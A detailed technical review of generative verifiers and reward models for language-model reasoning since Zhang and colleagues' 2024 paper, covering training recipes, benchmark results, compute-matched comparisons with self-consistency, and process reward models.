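# Generative verifiers since Lunjun Zhang's 2024 paper: follow-ups, costs and robustness

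## What Zhang and coauthors proposed in 2024 and what they measured

A generative verifier is a language model trained to judge in text whether a solution to a problem is correct. It usually writes out a check of the solution before giving a verdict of "Yes" or "No". The name comes from *Generative Verifiers* (2024), a paper by Lunjun Zhang and five coauthors, all affiliated with Google DeepMind. They proposed the method as a replacement for models that read a solution and return only a number.

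### Reward models and their uses

A reward model scores another model's output. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a problem, a solution and sometimes extra material, such as a known answer, and returns a number. Developers use that number to choose among finished outputs, to filter training data, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model (the policy) to produce outputs that score higher. A verifier is a reward model whose score represents the probability that a solution is correct.

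Zhang and colleagues tested their verifiers mainly through Best-of-N. A generator model writes N solutions to the same problem, the verifier scores each one, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. This helps because a language model often solves a hard problem on some attempts and fails on others. Accuracy can't exceed the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right, and only a perfect verifier would reach that limit. Self-consistency is an alternative that needs no verifier and takes less compute. It samples many solutions and picks the most common final answer.

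Until 2024 the usual verifier for reasoning problems was a scalar reward model, which outputs a number directly and writes no text (Zhang's paper calls its version discriminative). To build one, developers fine-tune a language model as a classifier. In Zhang's version the model reads problem and solution, and the raw score $z$ that it assigns to one special token goes through a sigmoid function to give $r$, a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes $-\log r$ on correct solutions and $-\log(1-r)$ on incorrect ones. Whatever checking the model does has to happen inside a single pass. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Zhang and colleagues put their explanation for the weakness of such models as a hypothesis: "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification". (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

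LLM-as-a-judge, an earlier method, prompts an off-the-shelf language model to assess an answer, sometimes with a reference solution as a guide. The model can write while it grades, but it hasn't been trained to grade, and it tends to do worse than a trained verifier on reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to grade answers and still let it write while grading.

### From a single word to an average over rationales

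In its simplest form the method adds a question after the solution, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and fine-tunes the model to produce the right word next. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes":

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution, $I$ the added question and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Using the probability and not the bare word matters for Best-of-N, since a verifier may well answer "Yes" to a dozen solutions and still has to rank them.

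Because the verdict is now ordinary text, the same model can also train on solving problems. Zhang and colleagues used a joint loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{verify}}) + \lambda \, L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{correct}})$$

Both terms are the standard supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to assign high probability to each next token of a target text. The targets are verdicts, with or without a rationale, in $D_{\text{verify}}$ and correct solutions in $D_{\text{correct}}$. The weight $\lambda$ was 1/4 for school mathematics and 1/3 for string puzzles. Adding solutions improved verification on every task in the paper, although too large a share made it worse. Training on written checks also improved generation, raising the share of problems for which the model produced at least one correct solution.

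The version that later researchers mostly mean by the method has the model write a rationale before its verdict. After the instruction "Let's verify step by step" the model goes through the solution, and only then comes the question and the probability of "Yes", which now depends on the rationale as well. One rationale may contain a slip, so Zhang and colleagues sampled several and averaged:

$$r_K(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v_i, I)$$

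Here $v_i$ is the $i$-th rationale and $I_{\text{CoT}}$ is the instruction to verify step by step. Zhang and coauthors call this majority voting, but the method averages probabilities rather than counting verdicts. $K$ was 32 by default.

An example with invented numbers shows how averaging can correct a verifier's mistake. Suppose solution A is wrong and solution B is right, and the verifier writes three rationales for each. For A, the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2; the first is high because that rationale missed the error. For B, they are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. With only the first rationale for each, Best-of-N would pick A, by 0.9 to 0.7. With all three, the averages are 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B, so it would pick B.

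### Where the training rationales came from

Training such a model requires examples of good checking. For two string puzzles (joining the last letters of a list of words, and sorting words alphabetically), a program could write error-free rationales. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, Zhang and colleagues had another language model write the rationales.

For each of about 7,200 training problems, Zhang and coauthors drew at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions from 50 generated ones. They prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, to grade each solution step by step in the role of a mathematics teacher. The prompt included a reference solution, which could be any model-written solution that reached the right final answer. They dropped every grading rationale whose verdict was wrong, and they discarded all rationales for a solution unless more than half of them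 agreed with the automatic answer checker. That checker rejects some right answers because of their format, and it accepts solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

The reference solution matters because filtering rationales by their verdicts is weak by itself. A grader that guesses gets a yes-or-no verdict right half the time, and the filter then keeps its worthless rationale. Rationales written with access to a reference solution produced a clearly better verifier, and so did training on several rationales per solution. The verifier was never given a reference solution, in training or in use. Its rationales still contain lines headed "Expected Answer", a format copied from the training data, and it has to work out that answer itself.

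As Zhang and colleagues stress, they needed no human annotators and no model stronger than the one that wrote the solutions. But Gemini 1.0 Pro was more capable than the models they trained as verifiers, which were Google's smaller, openly available Gemma models (2 to 9 billion parameters). The scalar reward models in the comparison learned only from correct-or-incorrect labels. Any advantage of the rationale-writing verifier could therefore come partly from writing rationales and partly from what a stronger model had put into the training text. The experiments do not separate these two effects.

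### A wrong solution that looks right

The paper's opening example is a GSM8K problem in which Tim cancels a cable package costing 60 dollars a month and subscribes to streaming services. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus cost 10 dollars each, less 20% for buying them together. The candidate solution misses the word "each", so it gives 8 dollars as the price of the bundle and 42 dollars as Tim's savings. The correct figures are 16 and 34 dollars.

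The scalar reward model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier wrote that two services at $10 each cost $20, or $16 after the discount, marked the step as incorrect and answered "No". Its score over the sampled rationales was 0.0015. On a problem about weight loss, the scalar model made the opposite error, giving about 0.04 to a correct solution that the generative verifier accepted.

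The authors chose these examples, and their appendix contains less flattering ones. On a harder problem about the equation of a line, the generative verifier gave a wrong solution an average score of 0.438. That is better than the scalar model's 0.827, but close to undecided. In a problem about scoops of ice cream, the verifier rightly rejected the solution, but its rationale works out a total of six scoops, then states that the answer is 4, and marks both lines as correct. The training recipe doesn't prevent this because it filters rationales only by their final verdict, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the rationale is sound.

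### Results on the benchmarks of the time

The main results compare Best-of-N under the rationale-writing verifier with the generator's success rate on a single attempt. On GSM8K, with solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On the string puzzles, where verifiers trained on lists of two to four words had to judge lists of five or six, it rose from 5% to 45.3%, nearly what a perfect verifier would have achieved. Verifiers trained only on grade-school problems also helped on harder material, raising the success rate from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and from 37.9% to 53.5% on the abstract algebra questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Zhang and coauthors already described GSM8K as probably saturated, and current models have saturated the other tests too.

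Much of each gain would have come from any decent verifier. For four mathematics subjects in MMLU, Zhang and colleagues printed the scalar reward model's result next to their own:

| MMLU subject | With generative verifier | With scalar reward model | Gain over scalar (points) | Generator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 53.5% | 50.0% | 3.5 | 37.9% |
| College mathematics | 56.1% | 53.0% | 3.1 | 47.6% |
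| High-school mathematics | 76.1% | 74.8% | 1.3 | 52.2% |
| Elementary mathematics | 91.1% | 90.6% | 0.5 | 80.1% |

In abstract algebra, the scalar model accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points. The remaining advantage is consistent but modest, and the table has no error bars. The advantage is larger on the harder subjects, as one would expect if written checking helps most where errors are subtle.

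Most of that advantage came from the rationales. Without them, when the model only had to say "Yes" or "No", the generative verifier was level with the scalar reward model or slightly ahead. Training also mattered, since small Gemma verifiers beat Gemini 1.0 Pro as an untrained judge, even though the judge also wrote 32 rationales per solution. The Gemma verifiers also beat verifiers built with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

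On MATH, the generative verifier matched the scalar model's Best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or about five instead of 32. This comparison excludes the rationales the verifier writes, which at the default setting number 32 per solution, or 160 for five solutions. The scalar model writes none. Some of the benefit required fewer rationales. On college mathematics, one rationale per solution could be enough to beat the scalar model, and on GSM8K, two sampled rationales did better than one written without random sampling.

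### What the experiments left open

Every task in the paper had an answer that a program could check, and the method relied on such checks to label solutions, find reference solutions and filter rationales. The experiments therefore don't show whether it works for tasks without such a check, such as writing an essay or giving advice. Zhang and colleagues also did not give the competing methods equal amounts of computation, an issue that two of the coauthors later revisited. They used their verifiers only to select among finished solutions, never as the reward in reinforcement learning. Compared with selecting from 32 candidates, training a policy against a verifier for thousands of steps creates far more opportunities to find errors that the verifier misses.

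For future work, Zhang and coauthors proposed supervising individual steps of a solution, training the verifier by reinforcement learning, and extending the method to coding, alignment, image generation and open-ended writing. They also wrote that using generative verifiers in reinforcement learning for language models "warrants further investigation".

### Reception, and two methods called GenRM

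Zhang led the project and ran almost all the experiments. Aviral Kumar and Rishabh Agarwal conceived it, and Agarwal implemented the grading with reference solutions. Arian Hosseini built the scalar and DPO baselines, Hritik Bansal handled word sorting, and Mehran Kazemi advised. *Generative Verifiers* appeared as a poster at two NeurIPS 2024 workshops and then at ICLR 2025. In March 2026, the ranking site Paper Digest ranked it 13th among the most influential ICLR 2025 papers.

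Zhang and coauthors abbreviate their method to GenRM, which has caused some confusion because Dakota Mahan and colleagues gave their own model the same name in an October 2024 paper from the company SynthLabs. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Zhang's GenRM scores one solution at a time by the probability of a word, while Mahan's compares two responses and takes a majority vote over which is better.

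Later authors also disagree about how generative Zhang's method is. The same survey classes it as a generative reward model "with scalar outputs". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) separates "probability-based" models, which use the probability of a word such as "yes" as the score, from "critique-based" ones, whose judgment is the text itself. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) calls Zhang's method "semi-scalar" and reserves "generative" for models that write their scores as text.

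Along with its label, the DeepSeek team raises the objection that the numerical scores vary little from one sample to the next, so averaging more of them may add little. But the direct evidence for this comes from a different model, which writes a critique and then scores it with a separate numerical output. Another of the team's results favours the kind of score Zhang and colleagues chose. When the team applied token probabilities to a judge that compares pairs of answers, eight samples raised its overall result by 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for plain voting.

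## Benchmark tests on human preferences and general requests

For requests that have no checkable answer, such as study notes or career advice, developers usually collect comparisons: two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. The label comes from a person or from another language model. The standard scalar reward model for such data follows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons:

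$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that response $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ for prompt $x$. Here $r$ is the score the model gives each response, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts the scores so that their differences predict the labels. If checking answers in writing helps beyond mathematics, a model that reasons in text should predict such labels better than these scores do.

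### Learning from its own rationales

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) replaced the formula with SynthLabs' GenRM, a language model that reads both responses and writes which one is better. One version names the better response immediately, and another writes a rationale first. Both start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

To train the second version, the team had the model write rationales and verdicts for labeled comparisons. In STaR-SFT (after an earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner), they kept the rationales that ended in the labeled verdict, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. STaR-DPO uses the failures as well. It pairs a rationale that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict on the same comparison, and minimizes

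$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(r_w, I_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_w, I_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(r_l, I_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_l, I_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}\right)\right]$$

Here $r_w$ and $I_w$ are the rationale and verdict that match the label, and $r_l$ and $I_l$ are the ones that don't. $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it, and the constant $\beta$ sets how close the model stays to that copy. The loss falls as the probability of good rationales, measured relative to the frozen copy, increases more than that of bad ones.

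In one of the team's examples, the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chose B as more detailed. The STaR-DPO model wrote that A lacked detail but chose it because the user had asked for two species.

The first training set was UltraFeedback, about 61,000 comparisons of responses to general requests. On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, STaR-DPO agreed with the label 73.9% of the time, about the same as the scalar models (73 to 74%). STaR-SFT reached 67.4%, no better than the untrained judge. Mahan and colleagues did not isolate the reason, but a plausible one is that the filter keeps reasoning that reached the correct verdict by luck, and imitation alone doesn't show the model what to avoid.

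The difference was larger on RewardBench, a separate benchmark of comparisons in chat, reasoning and safety. STaR-DPO scored 81.9%, the version without rationales scored 78.9%, and the scalar models scored lower still. Much of STaR-DPO's lead came from safety, where it scored 91.0% and the next-best model scored 81.8%. The version without rationales did about as well as STaR-DPO on chat and reasoning.

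A second experiment used UltraInteract, a dataset of worked mathematics, code and logic problems. On held-out UltraInteract data, the scalar models scored about 94% and STaR-DPO scored 90.2%. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, however, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than random guessing, while STaR-DPO scored 87.2%. The scalar models had apparently learned features of their training set that did not generalize to RewardBench. Voting over 32 rationales raised scores in every case, by 1.6 to 4.9 points depending on the datasets.

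### Rationales written with the answer in view

As a shortcut, Mahan and colleagues also showed a model the correct verdict, asked for a rationale leading to it, and fine-tuned their judge on the results. This matched STaR-DPO on both training datasets but scored below even the untrained judge on RewardBench. The team hypothesizes that the judge had learned to imitate text it would not have written itself, so on unfamiliar tasks it produced rationales unlike those in its training data and its verdicts got worse.

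A test with GPT-4 partly supports this. The team selected GPT-4's rationales by their verdicts instead of having them written to fit a known verdict. After one round of training on these rationales, the small judge scored 69.6% on RewardBench, well below where it had started. Two further rounds on its own rationales raised the score to 78.3%. This suggests that the problem was training on another model's text, more than using rationales written with the verdict already known. But when a larger Llama model supplied the rationales for the first round, the judge scored 77.1% after that round and fell to 63.4% after the same two further rounds, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

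The verifiers of Zhang and colleagues have the same weak point, since they also learned from another model's rationales. However, the model that wrote those rationales could see a reference solution. A grader with a reference solution still has to find where the candidate solution goes wrong, whereas a grader with only the verdict can invent a reason. The Gemma verifiers did transfer from grade-school to competition problems, but those tasks are more alike than general requests and safety. The SynthLabs results are therefore a reason to test reference-guided verifiers on less similar tasks, and don't show that the recipe fails. The recipe can't be used unchanged for open-ended requests, because a reference solution can't be chosen by its final answer.

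DeepSeek's experiments suggest a middle position. Liu and colleagues told a model which response was best for part of their training data, and found that it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Removing these hinted examples still lowered the judge's overall score after the first training stage, from 68.8 to 68.0. Removing the unhinted examples instead lowered it to 67.4.

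### DeepSeek's judge and its principles

The judge in those experiments, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, is a version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each request, it first writes its own principles and gives each a weight. For a coding question, these might be correctness (40%), readability (30%), handling of special cases (20%) and efficiency (10%). It then critiques each response against the principles and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Because it scores responses separately, it can handle one, two or many at a time.

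The idea came from a small experiment. Principles that GPT-4o wrote for itself did not improve its judgments. Liu and colleagues then kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts and gave those to Gemma 2, whose accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. Since the selection relied on the right answers, this gain measures how much good principles would help a judge that could find them.

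Training has two stages. In the first, a larger DeepSeek model judges each labeled example three times, and the team discards wrong judgments along with examples that the model always gets right. The judge learns from the rest, mixed with about a million general instruction examples. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The judge writes four judgments of the same example, and each gets a reward of 1 if the labeled best response alone has the highest score, and −1 otherwise. The update makes judgments with rewards above the average of the four more likely. The reward depends only on the final scores, not on whether the principles or critiques are sound.

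The team tested the judge on four sets of comparisons and averaged the results:

- RewardBench.
- PPE Preference, which consists of people's choices between responses.
- PPE Correctness, which pairs right and wrong answers to checkable questions.
- RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

The reinforcement learning stage raised the average from 68.8 to 69.9. A version that wrote no principles reached only 67.5.

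To use more than one judgment, the system adds up the scores:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the score of response $i$ in judgment $j$. Summing produces finer distinctions than a single score from 1 to 10, and breaks ties. In one example, two responses contain code for a number sequence, and the first has a stray term in its formula. The first judgment wrongly faulted both and gave each 8 points. The next two favored the correct response by 9 to 5 and by 10 to 7, for a total of 27 to 20.

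A meta reward model can filter the judgments before the system adds up their scores. This scalar model predicts whether each judgment's verdict is right, and the system keeps the higher-rated half. In the code example, it gave the mistaken first judgment −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7. Its training labels record only whether a verdict was right, so it too learns indirectly whether the reasoning is sound.

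The judge averaged 67.9 over the four benchmarks with one sampled judgment, 71.0 with 32, and 72.8 with 32 and the filter. The last score is above the 71.3 that the team lists for GPT-4o. The gain from using 32 judgments is smaller when compared with a single judgment made without sampling, where the judge always chose its most likely next word. That judgment scored 69.9, so using 32 adds 1.1 points, and the filter adds another 1.8.

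### Where the scalar model did better

Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry model from the same Gemma base, using the comparisons from the reinforcement learning stage. It scored 66.7% on PPE Correctness, compared with 59.8% for their generative judge and 50% for random guessing. This is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, even though the questions were checkable and written checking ought to help most on such questions.

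| Task | Scalar model | Generative judge | With 32 judgments and filter | Shown the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 68.8% | 64.8% | 68.1% | 98.2% |
| MATH | 73.2% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 56.8% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 99.8% |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 68.8% | 50.1% | 50.8% | 86.6% |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 66.0% | 59.8% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
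| Average | 66.7% | 59.8% | 63.2% | 91.6% |

Much of the gap comes from the programming task, where the generative judge performed at about chance level and more judgments barely helped. Without that task, the average difference shrinks from 6.9 points to about 4.

The DeepSeek team suggests that scalar models pick up hidden features of right and wrong answers, while a generative judge has to work through the problem and needs stronger reasoning than this one had. Two results fit that account. When the judge could see the correct answer, it was right 91.6% of the time, so it could usually compare answers but not solve the problems itself. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for long reasoning, scored 95.6% on a sample of RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the judge scored 83.8%.

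The two studies also gave their models different tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers only on mathematics, to decide whether a solution was correct. DeepSeek's judge handles general requests, and its instructions list adherence to the request, usefulness, detail and relevance as standing criteria. It has to add correctness as a principle of its own. The mathematics verifiers learned from rationales written with access to a reference solution, and each of their scores was an average of 32 probabilities. The generative judge's 59.8% in the table comes from a single set of whole-number scores. Any of these differences could affect the results, and neither team varied them one at a time.

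Results on general requests are also mixed. The scalar model did better on PPE Preference, the only set made up of people's own choices, by 68.3% to 64.7%, and was slightly ahead on the helpfulness half of RMB. The generative judge did better on harmlessness, picking the better of two responses 76.1% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the scalar model. SynthLabs' rationales also helped most on safety. This may be because judging whether an answer is harmful requires reading the request closely, and a general preference for full, helpful answers can mislead a scalar model.

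Even the generative judge's small overall lead over the Bradley-Terry model, 69.9 to 68.6, is uncertain. Liu and colleagues list RewardBench scores of 81.7% for the Bradley-Terry model and 87.1% for PairRM, a scalar model that reads both responses together, but averaging the category scores they report gives the reverse. If the category scores are right, the Bradley-Terry model's overall average is about 70.0, about the same as the generative judge's.

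### Averaging probabilities

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek base their doubt about averaging token probabilities mainly on CLoud, a model that writes critiques and produces a numerical score separately. Taking eight samples raised CLoud's overall score by 0.3 points, although the critiques varied a great deal. The judge that scores with token probabilities is a closer test, and it gained 1.1 points from eight samples. It had gone through the same two training stages as the team's own model.

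This gain is smaller than the 2.7 points of DeepSeek's judge, but both are measured against a single sampled judgment. Against each model's unsampled judgment, the gains are 0.3 and 0.7 points. The 1.1 points also combine the effects of taking more samples and of using probabilities, because the single-sample baseline used plain verdicts. The evidence supports a modest advantage for summing scores over averaging probabilities, but it doesn't show that averaging probabilities is useless.

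*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a later benchmark that compares the scoring rules more directly, tests whether reward models can follow different users' wishes. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and, for each response, a prompt that makes it the best choice. In an item on the meaning of armed robbery, a terse legal definition suits someone preparing court documents, while a long, chatty explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. Every prompt comes in two paraphrases, so the benchmark can measure whether a model ranks the responses the same way when only the wording changes.

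Zhou and Li asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, whether each response was good, and used the log-probability of "YES" as its score. They compared this with two other ways of prompting the same model and with trained scalar models:

| Scoring method | Right in pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model in pairs | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
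| Probability of "YES" | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Ranking all four at once | 58.23% | 36.84% | 1.64% |
| Whole-number score, 1 to 10 | 43.77% | 20.02% | 44.45% |

Among the prompted methods, the probability score was clearly the most accurate. Whole-number scores did worse than random guessing (50%) because ties count as errors, a problem that DeepSeek's judge reduces by summing scores. The probability score roughly matched the best scalar model on reasoning (65.69% against 65.85%) and was 5 points behind on writing, but its larger weakness was consistency.

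These results cover only the scoring rule. The Qwen model had no training as a verifier and wrote no rationale. Its instructions were to judge relevance and factuality, but the benchmark's four responses differ mainly in style. The results therefore don't show how well a trained verifier that reasons about the user's needs would perform.

### Labels and reference answers

Some questions fall between sums with one answer and requests for advice, because they have a right answer that can be worded in many ways. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that simple rules could check the answers to only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data, and to 45.4% of questions across subjects such as medicine, law and economics. Their verifier compares the end of a response with an expert's written answer and gives a verdict without a rationale. The probability of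 that verdict can serve as the reward.

A small verifier was enough to compare responses with reference answers. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 verdicts from a model ten times its size, then used it to train another model by reinforcement learning. That model's accuracy on questions across subjects rose from 15.0% to as much as 31.2%. Accuracy reached 24.2% when the same training algorithm used a rule that looked for the reference answer in the response. With more data, the runs using the rule got worse, while those using the verifier kept improving. However, the large model also graded the final tests, which may favor models trained with a verifier that learned from its verdicts. Its grades did agree closely with GPT-4o's.

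Judges for open-ended requests need trusted verdicts on which response should win, a different kind of verdict from an expert's answer. SynthLabs' filter and its good and bad pairs depend on these verdicts, as do DeepSeek's rewards and its meta reward model. People don't have to write rationales for these methods, but a person or an AI model still has to supply the verdicts. UltraFeedback's verdicts come from an AI model, and Liu and colleagues relabeled part of that dataset because of concerns about its quality. Their training data also included checkable answers. When they removed all comparisons built from MATH problems, the judge's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 78.3% to 70.4%.

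Labels for open-ended requests can also be disputed. In one of DeepSeek's examples, a user complains that an assistant's cryptocurrency prices are out of date. One response says that it has no access to live prices and explains where to find them, while the other gives a new list of prices. DeepSeek's judge scored the first higher, 7 to 5, although its critique called the second response's prices accurate, which the judge had no way to check. The benchmark labels the second response as better, so Liu and colleagues count the judgment as a failure, though many users would also have chosen the first.

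## Comparisons at equal compute, for whole solutions and single steps

Early papers on generative verifiers usually plotted accuracy against the number of solutions sampled, which leaves out the compute used to check them. A verifier that writes 32 rationales per solution appears at the same point on the axis as a scalar model that reads each solution once.

On MATH, the generative verifier of Zhang and colleagues needed 5 solutions where the scalar model needed 32, using its default of 32 rationales per solution. If a rationale is as long as a solution, writing and checking the 5 solutions takes 5 × (1 + 32) = 165 solution-lengths of text. The scalar model takes 32, plus a quick reading of each solution, so the generative verifier requires about five times as much text. The two would break even at about five rationales per solution, but the 6.4-fold saving in solutions was obtained with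 32.

### Self-consistency at the same budget

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared generative verifiers with self-consistency at the same compute budget. Two of the paper's three lead authors, Hritik Bansal and Arian Hosseini, had worked on Zhang's 2024 paper.

Their cost formula starts from the fact that a language model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If a solution has $T_S$ tokens and a rationale has $T_V$, then $S$ solutions with $V$ rationales each take $2P(T_S S + T_V S V)$ operations. Dividing by $2P\,T_S$ expresses the cost in solution-lengths:

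$$C(S, V) = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where $\lambda = T_V / T_S$ is the length of a rationale relative to a solution. For self-consistency $V$ is 0, so the cost is simply $S$. Singhi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 for fine-tuned verifiers and 1 for prompted ones. These values come from the length limits they imposed, and actual lengths may have differed. The formula also assumes that the same model solves and verifies, and it ignores the cost of reading.

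In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote solutions to 128 MATH problems and a fine-tuned copy of it judged them. The copy was trained on rationales that GPT-4o wrote with access to a correct solution, much as in Zhang's recipe. With 32 rationales per solution, the verifier matched self-consistency using a quarter as many solutions. However, it needed 8 times as much compute to match self-consistency and 128 times as much to beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8%.

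Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions. After that, more samples rarely change which answer is most common, so extra compute improves accuracy only with a verifier. But verification takes a lot of compute. By the formula, 256 solutions with 32 rationales each require 256 × 65 = 16,640 solution-lengths.

Other models and tests gave the same pattern with very different multiples:

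| Model and type of verifier | Test | Compute to match self-consistency | Gain at a higher budget | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 70B, prompted | GPQA | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | score nearly doubled | 256× |
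| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The gains were largest on hard problems. On the most difficult of MATH's five levels, the Llama 8B verifier improved on self-consistency by up to 30% in relative terms. On AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, it nearly doubled the score although it had trained only on MATH. When a model is seldom right, its most common answer is likely to be wrong, but a verifier can still pick out a correct solution. Some of these results come from few problems, though. A year's AIME has 30 and the GPQA sample had 64, so a 2.5% gain on GPQA is one or two problems.

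QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, needed the least extra compute to beat self-consistency, even without training as a verifier. A fine-tuned verifier based on Llama 8B, a weaker model, matched the accuracy of a prompted one with up to 16 times less compute. In most cases a verifier needed at least 32 rationales per solution to do well, which suggests that single rationales were unreliable. More capable models may need fewer, so the multiples in the table are unlikely to hold for current systems.

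Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between solutions and verification rationales. If there are too few solutions, none may be correct, but the verifier may miss a correct one if it generates too few rationales. For Llama 8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of rationales per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many rationales per solution. The best number of solutions also grew faster than the number of rationales for Qwen 7B (exponents of 0.75 and 0.32) and Llama 70B (0.69 and 0.43).

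Self-consistency picks the most common answer, so it requires answers that a program can count. It can't serve as a baseline for open-ended tasks such as essay writing, where no two responses are the same. For these tasks, the alternatives to a generative judge are a scalar reward model or simply using the first response. DeepSeek's judge gained a few points from 32 judgments, but that gain still has to be weighed against generating 32 times as much text.

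### Adding a scalar model to the vote

Where answers can be counted, developers can also combine the vote with a scalar model's scores. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested this with a small scalar verifier of 1.5 billion parameters. In weighted self-consistency, each solution $s_i$ votes for its answer $a_i$ with its score $r(s_i)$ as the weight:

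$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} r(s_i)$$

If three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, they lose to two that give 15 and score 0.8 each.

On AIME 2025, with 32 solutions per problem, choosing the highest-scoring solution gave 60.8% accuracy, less than the 66.6% from plain voting. The weighted vote reached 68.8%, and a variant that penalizes answers with little support reached 69.1%. Scoring the solutions added 2% to the compute used to write them. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, took over 50% more compute than writing them all.

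With 13.8 minutes of compute, the scalar model with voting beat Heimdall by 15.3%. Its lead fell to 2.8% at 15.7 minutes, and Heimdall did better beyond about 22.5 minutes. Measured in operations, Heimdall overtook it at slightly more than the number needed to write 32 solutions, which is not an extreme budget for a hard problem.

Heimdall used about 76 times as much compute for checking as the scalar model, but a factor of roughly 20 comes from its larger size alone. Montgomery and colleagues combined Heimdall's scores with the vote, whereas Singhi and colleagues chose the solution their verifiers scored highest, regardless of how many others agreed. Part of the disadvantage that Singhi and colleagues found may therefore come from discarding the vote.

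### Checking each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so it can locate errors. The scalar version needs training data with a label for each step. Generative versions can give only a verdict on each step or write a rationale before each verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes both formats, each ending with a "Yes" or "No" for the whole solution.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built ThinkPRM from models that already reason at length. In one example, ThinkPRM checks a solution step in which cutting a unit cube from the corner of a 4 by 2 by 2 block leaves the surface area at 40. It confirms the original area but is at first uncertain about the effect of the cut. It then works out that the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones, and marks the step as correct.

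To train ThinkPRM, the team had another reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled the individual steps. They kept 1,000 rationales whose verdicts matched the human label at every step. That used about 8,000 step labels, while the scalar model in the comparison trained on all 712,000. Both models trained only on mathematics, but ThinkPRM still beat the scalar model by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems.

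Filtering rationales by human step labels also worked better. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered only by the final verdict, as Zhang's team had done, they kept almost twice as many rationales but got a clearly worse verifier.

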